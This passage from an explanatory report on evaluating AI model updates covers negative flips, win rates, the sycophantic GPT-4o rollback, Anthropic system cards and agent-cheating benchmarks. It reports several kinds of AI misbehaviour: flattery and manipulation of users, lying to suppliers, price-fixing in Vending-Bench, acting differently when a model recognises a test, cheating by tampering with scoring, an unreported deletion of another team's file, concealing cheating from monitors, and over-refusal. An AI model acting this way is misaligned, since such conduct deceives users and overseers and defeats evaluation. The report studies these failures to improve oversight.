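Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent the flips by training the new version's adapter further on the same task. If the model's top prediction for a word or part of a word in the training text is correct, this training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version. Otherwise, it moves them towards the old version's.

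For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of items and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The higher accuracy explains some of the reduction, because a model that makes fewer errors tends to have fewer flips. But flips also fell as a share of the remaining errors, from 38% to 30%.

The method helped less with updates that brought large gains. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 30.0% to 27.0% and hardly changed the flip rate. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it made flips on HellaSwag slightly more common. The method also requires an extra round of training for each task, and Echterhoff and colleagues warn that it could pass on the old version's biases, though they didn't test whether it does.

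### Separating real losses from chance

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers will differ between versions by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) checked for this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real change. Such checks are rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this one as the closest published counterpart to its own test for noise.

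Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test, adjusted for the number of questions, showed that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the version labels at random, this procedure almost never found a change.

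| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
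| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every update, the new version did reliably worse on some questions in every test, even where the average score rose. The researchers had chosen tests on which these models were neither always right nor always wrong, so the share of questions with such losses would probably be lower on easier tests.

They also looked at what a team would have seen with only one attempt per question. Across these six comparisons and three direct ones between GPT-5.4 and Sol, single attempts produced 175 negative flips. Only 87 of these were on reliably worse items, of which there were 202. Single attempts can give a reasonable idea of how many answers got worse, but they don't reliably show which ones.

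### Why losses are hard to predict

If a developer could predict which answers an update would damage, it could send those requests to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that predict such damage in five updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

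Across the five main updates, the share of formerly correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The lowest rate was for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on GSM8K, and the highest was for the Mistral update on a harder mathematics test, although accuracy rose in both cases. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the rate was between 25% and 29% for every update. Some of the old versions' correct answers on that exam must have been guesses, so not every answer that became wrong reflects lost knowledge.

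The simplest warning sign was the new version's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer. Others included the gap in probability between its two most likely options and how widely it spread its attention over the prompt. Some signs compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much the update had changed the probability of each word in an answer or the model's internal representation of the text. Sheng and Lu tested whether each of the other signs improved on confidence alone. They scored predictions by how often a randomly chosen flip ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 50%.

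On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 82% to 85%. On programming and harder mathematics, changes in word probabilities often added information, but the best indicator varied with the update, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer matters. Confidence may capture most of the risk in a multiple-choice answer because the answer is a single choice, whereas a program that a model writes fluently and with high confidence can still fail because of one line. Some of the programming results rest on as few as ten flips.

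These scores also depend on knowing which questions the old version got right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu then used signals that compare the two versions to pick out the riskiest 10% of requests, and simulated sending those back to the old version. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in a third. The old version corrected some of the new version's errors but also failed on requests that the new one would have handled correctly. For now, a team that wants to find which answers have become wrong needs test questions with known answers.

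### When the format changes and the answer doesn't

Even when the correct answers are known, the scoring rule can determine whether a change counts as a loss. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 programming problems and ran its output directly. The share that worked fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June, but the June version had added formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed these marks, the share for June was 70%, compared with 52% for March.

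The first version of the study didn't include that correction. In their critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that this version penalised the newer model for trying to be more helpful. They also objected that a test asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime used only prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task and only the default guess had changed.

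The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites and still reports a fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its results may differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's because of the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a prime factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the study's range have one. The March version may have correctly classified many of those easier cases.

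The critics distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour and conclude that only GPT-4's behaviour had changed. They accept that a change in behaviour can disrupt users as much as a loss of capability, since either can break a program that runs the model's code.

The same ambiguity appears in newer models. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when Xu and Wu used a looser rule that doesn't penalize surface formatting. The strict score is more relevant to a company whose software needs an exact format, while someone reading the answers may care more about the loose one.

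### What a preference verdict leaves out

Many of the prompts in a self-relative win rate have no answer key, so a judge compares the two versions' answers. Suppose a judge does this for the 1,000 questions above, always preferring a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise declaring a tie. The new version has 130 wins and 80 losses, for a win rate of 52.5%. A team that keeps the verdict for each prompt can list the 80 losses, but they aren't visible in the win rate alone, just as they aren't visible in a change in average accuracy.

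Verdicts about which answer is better can't identify the 170 questions that both versions got wrong. If the judge prefers the new version's answers on 120 of these because they are better written, the win rate rises to 56% with no change in accuracy. The judge can also miss an error in a confident new answer and prefer it to a correct old one, in which case the records count a negative flip as a win.

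In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences between answers, and compared the result with the version before that training. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the new version on 37.6% of prompts and the old one on 24.1%, a win rate of about 57%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, slightly preferred the old version. The average of six benchmarks also gave little sign of this drop, falling by less than two points while the score for truthfulness rose by 17. The declines in self-rewarding training were much smaller, and a different training method lowered this model's GSM8K accuracy only to 34.6%.

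### Reporting losses by category, severity and subgroup

Breaking the results down by category can recover much of what an average hides. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions are about medicine:

| | Questions | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 100 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 5 | 15 |
| Everything else | 900 | 68.9% | 75.6% | 125 | 65 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 130 | 80 |

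Someone deciding whether to use the model in a clinic would learn far more from the first row than from the last. Xu and Wu's results include a smaller example. From GPT-5.4 to 5.5, the average score on the knowledge test rose from 63.4% to 65.7%, but the score on its 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. The medical score then rose to 74.4% with Sol.

Results from small categories can mislead. The same test has only six law questions, on which GPT-5.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5.4. Checking many categories also produces false alarms. If a team checks 20 unrelated categories at the usual 5% threshold and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have. The team can guard against this by choosing the categories in advance and repeating any worrying result on new questions.

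Counting losses gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a dangerous dose, so someone also has to grade how much harm each loss could do. Echterhoff and colleagues report the average size of a loss separately from its frequency, but they measure size by similarity to a reference summary. By that measure, a summary with one wrong digit in a phone number would score almost the same as a correct one.

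The overall win rate can also hide losses that affect only some users. If the new version got worse only on prompts in Yoruba, the overall win rate might barely change. A separate win rate for each language would reveal the loss, provided that the judge can tell good Yoruba answers from bad ones.

Resistance to attack also needs its own tests. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers on images altered slightly to fool them. Newer classifiers that resisted more of these attacks on average still failed on some images that had not fooled the old ones. They usually classified the unaltered versions of those images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the loss.

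Even a detailed list of negative flips covers only questions the old version answered correctly. A category may have no negative flips because the old version got every question in it wrong, so readers also need each version's accuracy in that category.

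## Released models: the GPT-4o update and comparisons with earlier models

A search for negative flips would miss flattery, because there is no answer key for it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that users in a live trial had liked. The company withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

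### How OpenAI reviewed its updates

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, the company often tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single candidate and then put the candidate through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts.
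- In expert testing, experienced staff talked with the model at length to see whether anything felt wrong. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version while the others kept the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used each version.

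In the A/B test, real users compared the update with the previous version on their own prompts, which is about as realistic as such a comparison can be. The offline and safety evaluations are absolute benchmarks, so OpenAI had both relative and absolute evidence before it released the update.

### Good changes that combined badly

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

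Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4 points. With one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6 points, and with two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training makes the model more likely to flatter.

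OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the thumbs-up signal was too easy to exploit, though this is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's account.

### The warning that OpenAI overruled

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's account doesn't include a win rate or the number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

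None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unfavorable impressions. It released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called wrong.

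Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He argues that a team with that many signals can easily assume it has measured everything important and give too little weight to what it hasn't measured.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

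OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial to users who want to give feedback, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

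The promise to act on impressions may be hard to keep. Lambert observes that models often seem odd and that it can be very difficult to identify what is wrong. If testers have vague doubts about most candidates, a company that always acts on such doubts will hold back many good updates.

### What the GPT-4o case establishes

The case shows that users can like a new version that has a serious fault, but not that they liked it because of the fault. The update included other changes that may have been improvements, and Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate.

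Experiments on judges suggest that flattery helped, since rewriting a losing answer to be more flattering often made it win. A/B tests may be especially vulnerable to this because the person rating the answer is nearly always the one who asked the question. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, someone who has asked whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave, while a stranger rating the same answer has less reason to be pleased.

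Breaking the results down by subject might not have helped. If people enjoy flattery most when they ask for personal advice, the new version would have had its highest win rate in the conversations where it did the most harm. Users also give a thumbs-up based on how they feel when they read an answer, but the harm from encouraging an impulsive decision may come weeks later.

A fixed baseline would probably have produced the same result if the same users had been the judges, so the problem did not come from using the previous version as the baseline. OpenAI's absolute benchmarks missed the flattery because none of them tested for it. If the company had written a few hundred prompts that tend to elicit flattery, running both versions on them would have been a good way to detect the change. Keeping the previous version available also let OpenAI undo the update quickly.

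### How Anthropic measures alignment across releases

Developers now publish much more about alignment when they release a model. The main document is the system card, which reports the safety and capability tests the developer ran before release. Anthropic's cards are long and often compare a new model with earlier ones. Some cover both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser restrictions for approved users in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

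Anthropic's broadest alignment test is its automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, describes the version used for Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in this line. A language model acting as investigator placed the model under test in simulated situations. The investigator could play the user, invent the results of the model's actions, and go back to try a different approach. Another model then scored the behaviour on about 30 measures, including honesty and safety. The audit used about 1,150 written scenarios and ran 2,300 sessions for each model.

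The audit is therefore an absolute benchmark. Anthropic also combines the results into an overall level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people and helping users with harmful requests. It describes that level mostly by comparison with earlier models, so readers learn that a model is "slightly" better or worse than another.

### Two claims from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, but slightly more than Opus 5. Sonnet 5 dates from 30 June and Opus 5 from 24 July, so this comparison covers only a few months.

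Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that it had the best audit scores of any model to date, a much broader claim. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in the audit. For requests that break Anthropic's usage rules, the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) mostly compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.

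Both models improved in some ways and got worse in others:

| Model | Better than earlier models | Worse than earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Ignored explicit limits less often; invented inputs less often; made fewer false claims to have finished a task | Cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5; less honest under pressure; more undesirable answers to single harmful requests |
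| Opus 5.5 | Took fewer actions that are hard to reverse; stayed within set limits more often; handled conversations about biological weapons better | Handled surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5; slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal drugs; refused malicious agent requests least often of the models tested |

The last result for Opus 5.5 comes from tests in which it worked as an agent, writing code or operating a computer, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. The model also helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in those tests, so part of the change may be a general willingness to help. A company could see this as progress if it wants fewer needless refusals, but probably not if it is worried about attackers.

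"Less honest under pressure" means that Mythos 5.1 more often followed a system prompt telling it to state something it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. This is a real loss of honesty that the overall comparison with Mythos 5 doesn't show. Likewise, the claim that Opus 5.5 is the best-aligned model rests on the audit, while the losses in the table come from other tests in the same card.

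### Whether the old models took the same test

A claim to the best score "to date" requires comparable scores for the older models. The audit used about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview and roughly 2,000 for Opus 5.5. If the new scenarios are easier, an unchanged model would get a better score, and if they are harder, a real improvement could look like a decline. Running the older models on the new scenarios solves this problem, but copying their scores from old cards would not support the claim.

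The source of the scenarios can also bias a comparison with an old model. Before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its alignment testing to include long tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Suppose a developer collects 100 situations in which the old model misbehaved once, but would misbehave only half the time if tested again. A new model that misbehaves equally often will fail in about 50 of them. If the developer compares this with the original 100 failures, the new model will seem twice as safe. Rerunning the old model would also produce about 50 failures, showing that the two are equally safe in these situations.

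Even a rerun doesn't completely remove the bias if most of the incidents came from one model, because they reflect that model's weaknesses and a new model may have different ones. Tests based on real incidents are still useful for checking whether a known fault is gone, but they are less useful for ranking models unless the incidents come from all the models being compared.

People outside the company can check very little of this. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, makes this complaint about the Opus 5.5 launch page, which lists Anthropic's own measurements of the new model beside its measurements of the old one. Maier finds the page clear and doesn't accuse Anthropic of dishonesty. Anthropic also ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, although outside organisations tested the model too.

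Maier's chronology points to another difficulty, that a disappointing predecessor is easier to beat. Users complained that Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was worse than the version before it and refused too often, and Anthropic replaced it with Opus 4.8 six weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports better results than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, but less resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If Opus 4.7 was worse than its predecessor in some respect, part of the improvement in Opus 4.8 may only have reversed that decline. The complaints are weak evidence, however, since users of Anthropic's coding tool filed only 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April, the worst month on record.

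### Models that recognise the test

An audit score can also improve because a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during the audit. A judge scores each session from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the card for Mythos 5.2, gives these results:

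| Model | Release date in 2026 | Sessions affected by test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 43% |

Opus 5.5 was only one point above the model released just before it, but the total rise over three and a half months was 11 points. Readers can see this because Anthropic published figures for several earlier models.

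Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the audit sessions in which test awareness affects it and in 5% of the others. If awareness affects 32% of sessions, the model misbehaves in about 3.7% overall. If it affects 43%, the rate is about 3.3%. Misbehavior appears to have fallen by more than a tenth, although the model would behave no better with real users.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the effect is that large, or even whether it goes in this direction. A model that thinks a situation is artificial might take more risks because it believes nobody can get hurt. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic's card for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It also finds the card unclear about how common that awareness is, so the 43% may not mean quite what it seems to.

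### An outside comparison of old and new models

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, compares new models with their predecessors in a simulated business. Each model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. In the "arena" version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs per model and four arena games among the three new models.

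OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made an average of $14,428, 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, for example by inventing a competitor's quote. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Someone tracking only profits would have seen a large improvement but missed the change in honesty. Lying was not necessary for high profits, since GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from the same series, made $15,515 without it.

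Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card for that earlier OpenAI model, judged its alignment to be similar to that of previous models. GPT-5.5 was honest about prices in the vending test, so even if that judgement was right, it did not guarantee how the next series would behave.

Andon Labs found a clearer improvement in Claude. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. The two models played different games, so different opponents may account for some of the change. Even so, these rejections are better evidence of improvement than the absence of price-fixing alone would be.

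Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had called that model the most aligned to date on the behavioural audit. Opus 5 nevertheless fixed prices in every arena game. Both results can be true, because earlier models may have been worse overall. A model can therefore have the best score so far and still have a serious and easily repeated fault.

### Could these comparisons hide a longer decline?

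The Claude Mythos models show how a decline could escape notice. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 then improved on Mythos 5, but the executive summary of its card does not compare it with Mythos Preview. Suppose the three models would score 100, 96 and 98, in that order, on some measure of good behaviour. The card could truthfully call Mythos 5.1 an improvement on its predecessor, even though it would still be worse than Mythos Preview.

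Such a decline is harder to trace when developers report results in words rather than numbers. Anthropic described the overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 as comparably low to Opus 4.5's, while noting increases in some kinds. Small losses may be accumulating, but readers can't add them up when each model is described as "comparable" to or "slightly behind" the one before.

The published overall audit results don't show a steady decline. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, but Opus 5 then set a new best result. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 then set another best result. If the older models took the same tests, the small losses did not accumulate.

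Results on harmful requests are less reassuring. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on a similar measure. The second comparison doesn't include Mythos 5.1, so Opus 5.5 may be better or worse than Mythos 5.1. A single table of results on the same requests for every model since Opus 4.5 would show which.

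Anthropic's estimates of the overall danger have risen while the audit results have improved. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, notes that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If a new version misbehaves half as often but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by 50%.

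Later cards use a few broad categories for this risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated it "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models, so the risk rose within the same category. Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of the model's audit score. It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5, the model with the best audit results.

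The cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both refer to a risk report from August 2026, so these assessments kept the same starting point when Opus 5.5 replaced Mythos 5.1 as the newest model. But a fixed starting point doesn't determine how much change is too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's judgements about risk categories depend on impressions of whether a moderately more capable model has crossed a threshold.

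One example is a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. Without a limit set in advance, each model can be a modest step beyond the last, and the developer has no reason to stop at any particular one.

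## Fixed baselines and absolute benchmarks as alternatives

Readers of system cards could spot a decline over many releases more easily if a developer compared every model with one frozen reference model, or published every model's results on one unchanged test. But the choice of reference model can change how the models rank, and an unchanged test becomes less useful as models improve or are exposed to its answers.

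### How the baseline changes the ranking

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed baseline for the others. Of the 750 prompts, 500 were difficult requests from real users, such as software and mathematics problems, and 250 were requests for creative writing. Five open models acted as judges. Each judge also compared every pair of models directly, and the researchers checked each baseline's ranking against the ranking from these direct comparisons.

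They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so tau can be converted into a number of reversed pairs. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Strength among the 22 | Tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
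| Gemma 3 27B | Middling | 0.957 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 0.827 | 20 |
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 | 21 |

Very strong and very weak baselines rank models badly because they give most models the same result. A prompt helps to rank two models only if their results against the baseline differ. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts reveal little about which of the other models is better. Nearly every model beats a very weak baseline, so those results also do little to separate them. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of prompts separated a pair of models on average, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best baseline by this measure.

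The choice of baseline affected how well the rankings matched human judgment about as much as the choice of judge did. The researchers used tau to measure agreement between their rankings and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Depending on the judge, tau was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. When the judges compared every pair of models directly, the best judge's tau was 0.18 higher than the worst judge's.

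Even those direct comparisons agreed poorly with people. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, so between a quarter and a third of the pairs were in the opposite order from people's rankings. A well-chosen baseline recovers the judge's own ranking, which may differ from users' ranking.

Xu and colleagues also found that rankings changed with the baseline. When they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, the rank correlation (tau) with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.82 to 0.86. They used 20 quite different models, so the benefit for successive versions of one model could be larger or smaller.

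### How many prompts a baseline needs

Prompts that don't separate the two models are wasted, so a comparison through a baseline needs more of them:

total prompts = informative prompts needed / share of prompts that are informative

*Mediocrity is the key* calculates the numbers for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first column shows the better model's share of wins on the informative prompts.

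| Win rate on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best baseline (61% informative) | Total with o3 (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The study's 750 prompts are therefore too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably, even with the best baseline. If 54% of prompts are informative, which is the average across baselines, taking account of how clearly each answer won or lost reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930.

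These numbers matter for neighbouring checkpoints because such checkpoints often differ only slightly. Suppose a new version explains a drug's side effects more clearly than the old one, but o3 explains them better than either. A judge who compares each version with o3 records two losses and misses the improvement, which a direct comparison of the two versions could detect. Direct comparisons can also end in ties, but not because o3 beats both versions.

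The researchers therefore advise against using an outside baseline where a natural one exists, such as the training method that a new method is meant to improve on. When there are two or three models and no natural baseline, they recommend comparing every pair. Three models then need three comparisons per prompt, the same number as for comparing each with an outside baseline.

For a team choosing between a new version and the one in use, the current version is the natural baseline, so this advice supports comparing the two directly. But the study warns against using the results to draw conclusions about other pairs of models.

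To fully rank four or more models, the researchers recommend using a middling baseline and running a small trial first. In their data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

### When a baseline becomes too easy

As models improve, a middling baseline becomes weak by comparison. The study concludes that the baseline therefore has to change, which conflicts with the reason for fixing it.

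Suppose each version wins 60% of comparisons with the one before it, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. The first update raises the win rate against the original version from 50% to 60%. The eleventh raises it from 98.3% to 98.9%, a difference of about three prompts in 500. Both updates are equally large improvements, but the eleventh is hard to detect because the win rate has saturated.

Replacing the baseline restores the test's sensitivity, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If version 10 scores 95% against the old baseline and version 11 scores 55% against a new one, the two figures don't show which version is better. To connect the two sets of scores, the team has to run several versions against both baselines.

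Suppose version 8 scores 90% against the old baseline, and version 10 scores 95% against the old baseline and 50% against the new one. If gains in log-odds are additive, version 8 should score about 32% against the new baseline. If it actually scores 40%, and sampling error can't explain the gap, no single conversion can turn scores against the old baseline into scores against the new one.

Changing the judge causes a similar break, and it can be harder to avoid. As long as the prompts stay the same, a team can keep using a baseline's saved answers after the model is gone, but it can't save a judge that another company runs and may withdraw. Storing an open judge avoids this problem, but that judge may eventually be too weak to assess the models it compares.

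### A level, a threshold and a named harm

An absolute benchmark can show how often a model does something wrong, which a win rate can't. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public collection of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes and runs the tests itself, so developers can't choose which results appear.

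Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

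| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

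Suppose a developer replaced a model that cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash with one that cheats as often as Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If a judge noticed all the cheating and otherwise declared a tie, the new model would have a win rate of 72%, even though it still cheats on nearly one task in five. With the same judge, an update that cut cheating from 8.0% to 0.8% would have a win rate of only 53.6%, but that reduction might be what makes the model usable for unsupervised work.

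An absolute benchmark also lets a company set a threshold. For example, it could refuse to deploy any agent that cheats in more than 2% of runs, regardless of how often the previous version cheated. And because the benchmark measures a specific harm, developers can tell from a failure what needs fixing.

Small differences in the table should be read with caution because the score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between 0.8% and 50.9%, however, is far too large to come from a single scenario.

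The level also depends on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI used a language model to search the records of each run for rule-breaking. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its rates as minimum estimates, and a version that hid its cheating better would seem more honest.

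### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

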